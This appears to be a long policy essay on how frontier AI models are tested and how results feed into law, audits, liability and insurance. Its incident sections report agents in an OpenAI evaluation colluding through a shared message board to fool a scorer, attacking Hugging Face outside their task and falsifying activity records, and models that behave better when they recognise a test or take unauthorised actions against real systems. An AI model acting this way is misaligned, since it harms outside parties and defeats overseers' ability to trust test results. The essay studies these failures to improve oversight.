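Suppose a model does something dangerous with probability *p* each time someone gives it a certain kind of task. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect or predict another, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians set this chance at 5 per cent:

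(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to e<sup>−*np*</sup>. Since e<sup>−3</sup> is about 0.05, *np* must be about 3, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate *p* is about 3/*n*.

If a model completes 1,000 trials without a failure, an evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate on such tasks is below about 0.3 per cent. If people gave the model a million of these tasks a day, that could still mean up to 3,000 failures daily. To lower the bound to one in a million, the evaluator would need three million trials without a failure. That may be possible for short questions that are marked automatically, but not for a task that takes an agent 15 hours.

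Even this calculation is optimistic, because the trials in a test are often less independent than they look. Suppose an evaluator writes ten scenarios and runs each one 100 times. If the model's behaviour depends mainly on the scenario, the evaluator learns little more from these 1,000 trials than from ten independent ones. For ten trials, the exact bound is about 26 per cent.

The assumption also fails in real use for other reasons. An attacker who fails changes the request and tries again, and one who succeeds can repeat the method or share it, so failures come in clusters. Many copies of a model may also meet the same unusual situation on the same day and all respond badly. The test also has to resemble real use, because a thousand polite requests from researchers can't establish a limit on how often the model will fail when a criminal spends a week trying to misuse it.

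### UK AISI's hardest cyber test

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports results from the institute's most difficult cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, it had no planted way in.

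Each model started with a computer on the network but no login for it. Its task was to gain administrative control of the research systems without human help or further instructions. UK AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
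| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) quotes UK AISI's chief executive as having expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". The models also formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges.

The formula for a clean record also applies when every run succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs. If its true success rate were below about 78 per cent, that would happen less than 5 per cent of the time, so it can break into this network reliably. But every run was against the same network, so the results are much weaker evidence of how often it would succeed against others.

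UK AISI disclosed several ways in which Zero Energy was easier than a real target. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network had automatic protection on its computers but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. The network was small, and one important Windows protection was turned off because it worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Zero Energy also had none of the cloud services that most companies now use for logins and security, which made it different from a real target rather than easier.

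UK AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. They do seem to meet the condition about attacking a well-protected target from a high-level goal, although the router mistake removed part of the work. The test does not show that the models meet the other condition, which concerns unknown flaws in many real critical systems. The test was also very informative because it clearly separated GPT-5.6 Sol from its two successors. If every new model solves it, UK AISI will need a harder test to measure further progress.

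### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An evaluator may instead review a company's evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its intentions. Its eight main claims include that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that unknown severe misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the damage.

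*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had concluded. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

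The two organisations agreed on the level of risk, but for different reasons. A conclusion based on a model's weak capabilities no longer holds once there is a more capable model, but safeguards that work might also contain the next model.

Anthropic's argument also has the independence problem that affects a series of trials. It concludes that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" from four lines of evidence, each of which alone makes it "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is reasonable if they could fail only for unrelated reasons, but a model that was good at hiding its aims could distort both Anthropic's test results and its staff's everyday experience of the model.

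In November, METR looked more closely at whether models might speed up AI research enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic supplied a private version of its report and extensive other internal data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). With this greater access, METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, one of the thresholds the company uses to decide when to worry.

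### Corrections and publication

Evaluators make mistakes about complicated systems, and the developer can often correct them quickly. The developer may also have good reasons to remove a trade secret or a dangerous technical detail. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to have a formal chance to correct factual errors, but no influence over the conclusions.

Current contracts give developers power over what evaluators publish. Anthropic could veto or redact the October review, though it removed nothing and prompted only minor changes. In the Mythos 5.1 assessment, METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR could still publish its main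 conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and describe which ones mattered.

This is a trade-off between access and transparency. The review with the least access was published in full, while the assessment with much deeper access left readers unable to check most of the important evidence. Giving a regulator a confidential, unredacted copy, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for some cases, would help because the regulator could judge whether a redaction protected a secret or hid something embarrassing.

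Evaluators can also show how a company's comments changed their work. When Anthropic was revising its February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. Publishing both versions would be a good general rule, because readers can see whether the evaluator corrected an error or gave in to pressure.

### Products that recognise a test

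From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test from signals such as steering wheel movement. The software ran the nitrogen oxide controls properly during the test but cut them back on the road, where emissions rose far above the limit.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research non-profit, discovered the problem almost by accident while trying to show European regulators that diesel cars could meet strict American limits. It commissioned engineers at West Virginia University, who put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on ordinary roads in California. In their 2014 results, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both passed tests in a state laboratory. The third car, a BMW, was generally within the limit.

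Volkswagen blamed technical faults and updated the software in a recall, but California's regulator retested the cars and found that the problem remained. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have exposed the deception.

AI models can also recognise that they are probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. They can do this without being programmed to, because some of the text they learn from is about AI testing, and artificial test scenarios often contain details that a real user would be unlikely to supply.

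AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests in which, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation examines whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Considering the possibility does not mean the model was certain or behaved differently as a result.

But other experiments suggest that awareness can change behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes work in which removing a model's awareness of the test increased its covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the awareness themselves. It also suggests that evaluation awareness tends to make models look safer than they are.

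Test awareness could severely weaken the statistical evidence. Suppose that in 960 of 1,000 clean trials, the model considered that it might be in a test. If it behaves differently when the thought does not arise, only the other 40 trials provide evidence about that behaviour, and the upper bound rises from 0.3 per cent to about 7 per cent. Even this assumes that the model's written reasoning reveals every case of awareness, and Anthropic's risk report lists the possibility of undetected awareness among its limitations.

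*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that developers' policies and proposed regulations often make restrictions depend on test results. A model that looks harmless only in tests could avoid those restrictions.

Evaluators can make their tests more realistic by simulating the setting in which a model would work, and AISI has built a tool for this. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated work inside an AI laboratory to check whether four models would sabotage safety research. They also measured how well the models could distinguish a test from real use. Every alignment evaluation should probably report this measurement alongside its main result.

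Realistic tests may not be enough as models improve. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access to also counter a model's awareness of being tested when that awareness never appears in its written reasoning. Apollo would benefit from such access, but the argument is sound, since a black-box tester cannot see or alter what happens inside the model. However, altering a model's internal activity can have side effects, so a change in behaviour does not always show what the unaltered model would do.

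The closest equivalent of the road test would be for evaluators to study a sample of the work that models do inside companies and for customers, with protection for private data. This is possible only once a model is in use, so it cannot replace testing before release. But a large difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in use would be a clear warning, as it was with the Jetta.

### When the test causes the harm

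Unlike a car in an emissions laboratory, an AI system can damage things outside the test environment during an evaluation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their cyber skills.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how AI agents communicated during an evaluation in which OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. On 8 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents with those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal system. About 1,200 agents eventually used it as a message board and posted more than 70,000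 messages and files in five days.

Many of the agents worked together on ways to fool the automatic scorer. They wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Around 700 agents took part. In reasoning that METR examined, agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined in anyway.

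The incident also undermined the evidence that a test should produce. Agents learned to falsify parts of their activity records, and about 7 per cent of the records METR assessed contained small falsifications. Because the agents shared what they found, they achieved things that none could have achieved alone. An evaluator who tested them one at a time and assumed the results were independent would have underestimated what the group could do.

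OpenAI allowed the investigators to return twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. But it could redact non-public information, and METR admits that it made some editorial decisions to avoid discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for disclosing this. Still, an investigator of a serious incident should not have to worry about whether the company will invite anyone next time.

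Public testers have had similar accidents. In one UK AISI evaluation, staff deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access because a real attacker would have it. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In another case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

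Private evaluators have made mistakes too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to outsiders' real systems. All four occurred in tests built by the same partner, which had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records, but the search missed a set of tests that also had internet access, and the fourth case turned up later. A wider search of 481 million records found no other case as serious.

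Some of these failures were ordinary. Evaluators should confirm that a task is solvable before they launch thousands of agents at it, and check for themselves that a supposedly isolated system is isolated. Someone with the authority to stop the test should also watch it as it runs. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after its incident. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by October it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests, and was able to resume most of the work.

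Stricter isolation makes a test less realistic. An agent without internet access may fail at an attack it could carry out with ordinary online tools, and it can more easily recognise an obviously sealed environment as a test. Evaluators could partly solve this by building convincing copies of the online services an attacker would use. This is expensive, but evaluators should not test a dangerous ability at all if they cannot afford to do it safely.

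## Attaching consequences to the result

The steamboat act of 1838 punished most owners only after an explosion, while the act of 1852 required a boat to pass inspection before it could leave port. Laws on frontier AI are still closer to the 1838 act. No American statute requires a developer to pass a safety test before releasing a model, and fines under existing state laws are tiny compared with the revenue from a leading model.

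Lawmakers can make test results matter more by requiring developers to get approval before selling a model, hire auditors, or publish their findings. Governments can refuse to buy a model that fails, insurers can refuse to cover it, and courts can make its developer pay for harm. Developers can avoid some of these consequences much more easily than others.

### Laws and bills in December 2026

Three states have laws on frontier AI safety. California's SB 53 came first, followed by New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026. Only the Illinois law requires outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). In Massachusetts, a Senate provision was still in conference, where negotiators from the two chambers could change its terms.

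*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major proposals from members of Congress: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Congress has been slow to vote on AI, though. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

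| Law or proposal | Whom it covers | Who tests | What follows failure | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The developer, which must describe its use of outside assessors | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | An independent auditor that the developer hires | Up to $1 million for a first violation, then up to $3 million | 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 |
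| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it and whose models pose "systemic risk" | The developer and outside evaluators, with exceptions | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Developers that spend heavily on AI research | Independent verification organisations | The government can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards | Not law |
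| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Independent verification organisations | The developer cannot release the model | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary can block release, and the developer may face civil penalties | Not law; most rules would start after 18 months |

### Approval before release

A developer that needs approval and fails to get it loses all the revenue from the model, at least until it fixes the problem. Aircraft makers and drug companies already need this kind of approval. The MONITOR Act would require it for advanced AI, and Hashim and colleagues write that the act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

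Requiring a licence also means that a model can't be released until the regulator acts, so an understaffed agency causes delay, whereas one that has to step in to stop a release lets dangerous models through. CAISI is so small that either problem would be likely. Licensing seems better suited to the few models near a dangerous level of ability, and a power to block would probably be enough for the rest.

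Daily fines could be a poor substitute for blocking a release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would keep an advanced system off the market until it met safety criteria under a programme run by the Department of Energy, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The security company ObjectSecurity puts the penalty for violations at $1 million a day or more. A developer that earned $12 billion a year from a model would take in about $33 million a day, so it could pay the minimum penalty and keep selling unless a court ordered it to stop. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

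The easiest way to avoid an approval rule is to keep the model inside the company. A developer can still use it for research and coding, and it can still cause harm, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The SAFE AI Act would require testing before internal use too. Developers could also avoid an approval rule by describing a new model as an update or releasing it first in another country.

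### Who should be able to stop a model

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). These thresholds for damage and casualties match the definition of catastrophic risk in the July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), but requiring the risk to be "imminent" is much stricter, and a developer's admission that it cannot rule out a dangerous ability would probably not meet that requirement.

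The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) cites Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who objects that the draft requires the court to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but does not mention the harm the model might do if the court refused. The draft would also let evaluators certify themselves and let developers pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the result. Anthropic told Politico that these were "sensible policies", although its head of federal affairs later promised to revise the wording on state laws.

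A reasonable argument for involving a court is that a government that can stop any release can use that power against a company it dislikes. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft with its own treatment by the executive branch in mind. But a court case takes time, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. It would be safer to let the department stop a release for a few weeks and then make it justify the order to a judge. If the department were wrong, the developer would lose some revenue, a much smaller harm than the release of a dangerous model, which could happen under the draft while the court decides.

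Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further a month later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He opposes a general pause, but his plan includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would give outside evaluators two or three times the 30 days in Executive Order 14409.

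David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Capture can mean that large companies ask for rules only they can afford to follow, or that they shape the rules to suit themselves. The laws in California and Illinois partly address the first worry, since their heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The second worry is harder to dismiss, because a developer that chooses and pays an unlicensed evaluator has considerable control over its own test. Anthropic's October draft is more open to this charge than Amodei's November plan. Stricter rules for evaluators would reduce the danger of capture more than having no tests would.

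Britain's business secretary opposes mandatory testing at home. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Voluntary access has worked well for UK AISI so far, and most of the developers it tests are American, so it might gain little from a British law and could lose some goodwill. But while access is voluntary, a developer can withdraw its cooperation just when a result would be most damaging.

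### Calls for a ban or a pause

Some critics think testing is too weak, no matter who does it. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, organised a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it.

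Part of their case is that a developer has to train a model before anyone can test it, and by then the model may already be able to deceive its testers or escape. Models that recognise tests make this argument stronger. Massachusetts improved its tests after each boiler explosion, but if a test missed a model that could take control from people, there might be no chance to improve the test afterwards.

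Officials would still need measurements to decide which systems a ban covers. Reason's article on the bill, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), shows how quickly people disagree about this. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

The two approaches also overlap more than the debate suggests. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the Energy Department assess whether systems could reach superintelligence, and lists nationalisation as a possible response. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* welcomes this as taking superintelligence seriously. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, and Hashim and colleagues think it could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. Test results would then help determine when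 development has to slow down. The main drawback is that this power, like most of the act, would not take effect for 18 months. OpenAI would release two or three more major models in that time if it kept to its 2023 to 2025 rate.

### A duty to hire an auditor

The Illinois law requires each large frontier developer to publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the framework must cover security, outside evaluations and the risks of using models internally. Every year from 2028, an independent auditor checks whether the developer complies. Carahsoft, a government technology supplier, explains that the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and that the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the report.

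A developer that fails the audit does not have to withdraw anything. It may have to pay a fine of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $3 million about every half hour, so bad publicity would probably hurt it more than the fine.

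The developer writes the framework that the auditor checks, so it is legally safest for the developer to promise little. A commitment such as "We will consider appropriate safeguards" is almost impossible to violate. The state could prevent such vague commitments by specifying what developers must promise, but that requires agreed thresholds, which AI measurement still lacks.

In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) makes the more practical objection that the law describes a profession that does not exist. This is only partly true, because METR and others already do similar work, though they have too few people. The 18 months between the signing of the law and the first audits give firms a reason to train more people. California's auditor registry opens a year after the first Illinois audits, so Illinois will have to judge auditors without it.

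Developers that sign the EU's code of practice agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They can skip this if a model is at least as safe as another that has already been through the process, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. Those exceptions are sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could use the second to avoid outside testing by offering evaluators poor terms. Signing is also voluntary. Meta refused, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the AI Act.

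The White House has moved faster than any of these laws. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump announced in October, gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. An order like this can take effect within weeks, but this president or the next can drop it just as quickly.

### One national rule or many state rules

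The Business Software Alliance opposed California's two auditor laws because they would create a state-specific system while national and international standards were still developing. It warned that this could add to regulatory fragmentation, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The boiler industry had the same complaint when one boiler needed 22 stamps. But so far the states have mostly copied one another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California and New York, and that it bars local governments from adding their own AI rules.

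OpenAI supported the California laws and also asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. Capability-based rules apply to a model because of what it can do, while SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Computing is only a rough guide to danger. When Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024, he objected that it relied on a model's size and ignored whether the model was used in high-risk settings. But an official can estimate how much computing a developer used without testing the model. Capability-based rules require a test, and a developer that runs the test itself partly decides whether the law applies to it. A computing threshold could determine which developers must have their models tested, and the results could determine what else those developers must do.

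Until this autumn, most federal proposals would have overridden state laws on frontier AI. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was one of them, and one of its sponsors praised its uniform standards in a press release from the Office of Rep. Obernolte. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies with an override of state laws. Two days after that report, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to set binding standards but let states go further. None of the three main proposals now overrides stronger state laws. Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

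A federal minimum that states can exceed seems right while nobody knows which rules work. Overriding state laws would be easier to defend once a federal agency could update its own standards. Anthropic's October draft did not give an agency that power, so only Congress could have strengthened the federal rules.

### Publishing the result

California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, follow them, and release a report with each new frontier model. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

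A bad result can drive away customers, prompt investigations and give a plaintiff useful evidence, but only if somebody reads the report and acts on it. Few buyers can compare two developers' safety reports when each uses different tests. A hospital choosing a model to summarise patient records will probably pay more attention to accuracy and price than to its score on a virology test.

Disclosure has a mixed record even where the result is much simpler. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade for hygiene. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that inspection scores had risen and hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen. In 2019 Daniel Ho and two co-authors used more data and concluded that a salmonella outbreak before the reform explained the apparent fall in illness.

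Disclosure also favours a developer that never looks for problems, so it works better when the law specifies a minimum set of tests and a common format. Journalists and researchers could then at least compare developers on the same questions.

### Government purchasing

A government can make a test a condition of its contracts, often without a new law. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework includes such a condition, along with evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports and third-party audits. In its reply, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, points out that these requirements depend on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". It sees the blueprint as a sequence of steps, and the government has not finished the early ones.

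Cloud computing offers a precedent. Since 2011 a federal programme called FedRAMP has reviewed the security of cloud services before agencies use them. Providers generally pay an accredited outside assessor, and the process has often taken a year or more. Many companies accept this because federal contracts are valuable and a FedRAMP authorisation also reassures private customers.

AI developers have less to lose immediately. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to federal agencies for $1, so they had little revenue at stake, at least for the first year. But they presumably wanted larger contracts later, and a model that the government rejects on safety grounds would be harder to sell to banks. A developer could avoid the test by giving up federal sales or by submitting a separate version made for the government. Contracts could require the developer to test the public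 version too.

A July 2025 executive order told US agencies to buy only language models that follow principles of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". A safety condition set by executive order could change with every presidential election, so it would be better for Congress to set its main terms in law.

### Liability

Liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes, including harm from dangers that no test covers. In a negligence case, a plaintiff usually has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and either side can use an outside audit as evidence. Neither California's SB 53 nor the Illinois law gives injured people a right to sue over violations.

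The SAFE AI Act goes much further and would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position might then not have to prove the developer was careless. In October a House Democrat also proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Developers can limit their liability by making business customers accept the risk in their contracts, or by arguing that a user caused the harm. They can also run out of money to pay damages, which the legal economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a disaster, *H* the harm it would do, and *A* the developer's assets. Society's expected yearly loss is *pH*, but the developer's is only *p* times the smaller of *H* and *A*.

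Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. Society's expected loss is $100 million a year, while the developer's is $5 million. If a safety measure would remove the risk for $20 million a year, society would benefit, but liability alone would not make the measure worthwhile for the developer. This is a strong reason to test for catastrophic risks before release, although liability works quite well for smaller harms.

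### What insurers need and what they exclude

Insurance can make a company pay now for the risk of a future lawsuit. If the company fails an audit, its insurer can raise the premium, reduce the cover or refuse to renew the policy. Hartford did this with boilers. A hospital or bank that needs cover for an AI system could in turn press its supplier to pass an audit. A large developer can avoid pressure from insurers by setting aside its own money to pay claims.

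To set a price, an insurer has to estimate how often losses will happen and how large they will be. It needs results from the same tests for every client, so that it can compare them, and evidence that safeguards work in practice, such as how quickly staff can stop an agent that misbehaves. A general statement that an AI system is safe doesn't help much. The insurer also needs activity logs to settle disputed claims, and clients have to tell it when they switch to a new model. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in 2025, publishes a standard for AI agents, arranges audits against it and uses the results to sell insurance.

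Other insurers have been moving away from covering AI risk. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that adds them to a general liability policy can refuse claims for injury, damage or defamation arising from AI-generated content. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, wrote a broader exclusion, applying to almost any use of AI, for policies that protect directors and professionals. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion in damage that counts as catastrophic under the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

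One reason for the caution is that AI losses can all occur at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $10 million claim. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, total losses will exceed $200 million less than once in 500 years, so a modest reserve is enough. But if all 1,000 clients use the same model, and the 1 per cent is the yearly chance of a fault that affects them all, the insurer has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing $10 billion. Its expected loss is still $100 million, but it needs $10 billion available to cover the claims. An audit of each client would reveal this risk only if it recorded which models the client depends on.

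Insurers also have no history of catastrophes from which to estimate the risk. If ten developers operate for three years without one, that gives 30 developer-years of data. By the rule of three, the yearly risk per developer could still be as high as about 10 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), which is too imprecise for setting a premium.

Even if the risk were known, the insurance market would fail for losses larger than the developer's assets. In the example above, fair cover for the full $1 trillion would cost at least $100 million a year but save the developer only $5 million in expected losses, because the developer could go bankrupt instead of paying the rest, so it would not buy the policy. No insurer could offer it either, since all American property and liability insurers together have little more than $1 trillion beyond what they expect to pay out.

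Congress addressed a similar problem in nuclear power through the Price–Anderson Act of 1957. Operators must now buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owner of every reactor in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total above $16 billion. The law limits the industry's liability to that sum, and Congress would have to decide who pays for anything beyond it. Sharing the cost gives each owner a financial reason to care about the others' safety, but the limit means that owners do not bear the full cost of the worst accidents.

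A similar pool for AI would have only a handful of members, while the nuclear pool covers more than 90 reactors, so it would run out sooner unless each member paid far more. Compulsory insurance up to a few billion dollars would still be useful, because the insurer could lose money if the audit were wrong. The government would in practice carry the risk above that level, with or without a law requiring it, so it could reasonably insist on testing the models itself.

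## Keeping a result valid when the product changes or crosses a border

The Pittsfield boiler rusted after a state inspector had passed it, but its certificate stayed the same. Developers change software on purpose, sometimes every few weeks, and a test result applies only to the version tested. A testing regime for AI needs a rule for which changes leave an old result valid. It also needs a rule for results from other countries, since developers sell the same model almost everywhere.

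### A security patch that costs a product its certificate

American federal agencies that encrypt data must use cryptographic modules (the hardware or code that does the encrypting) that meet the FIPS 140 standard. The United States and Canada run the certification scheme together. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), an accredited independent laboratory tests each module, and government staff review the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate. The certificate names the module's version and the system on which the laboratory tested it.

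When a company repairs a security flaw in its certified module, the flawed version keeps its validation, but the repaired version has none because no laboratory has tested the new code. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016) nevertheless advises users to patch quickly and makers to get the new version validated afterwards, with a faster review for repairs to published flaws. According to atsec's *Zen, or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance* (2020), under an earlier edition of the standard NIST also waived its fee for such repairs, but a company that changed more than 30 per cent of the security-relevant parts had to start validation again.

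An agency that insisted on validated software could therefore end up running code with a known security flaw. In a January 2025 policy for cloud services, FedRAMP (2025) generally prefers a patched module without validation to a validated one with known flaws, though it allows exceptions, for example if the provider has blocked the flaw another way. Providers must disclose which versions they run, and those that rely on unvalidated updates must show that each new major version was submitted for validation within six months of release. This is a sensible compromise because users get the repair immediately and providers can't put off the retest indefinitely.

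### How long a retest takes

In October 2025, a module typically spent two to three months in testing and then 13 to 15 months in the government's queue. *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* (Lawlor, 2025) estimated that about 15 people ran the whole programme. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) reports that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, added algorithms designed to resist quantum computers in April 2025, and its certificate followed about 19 months later. Companies that had bought products with OpenSSL built in then had to wait for the makers to ship the validated version.

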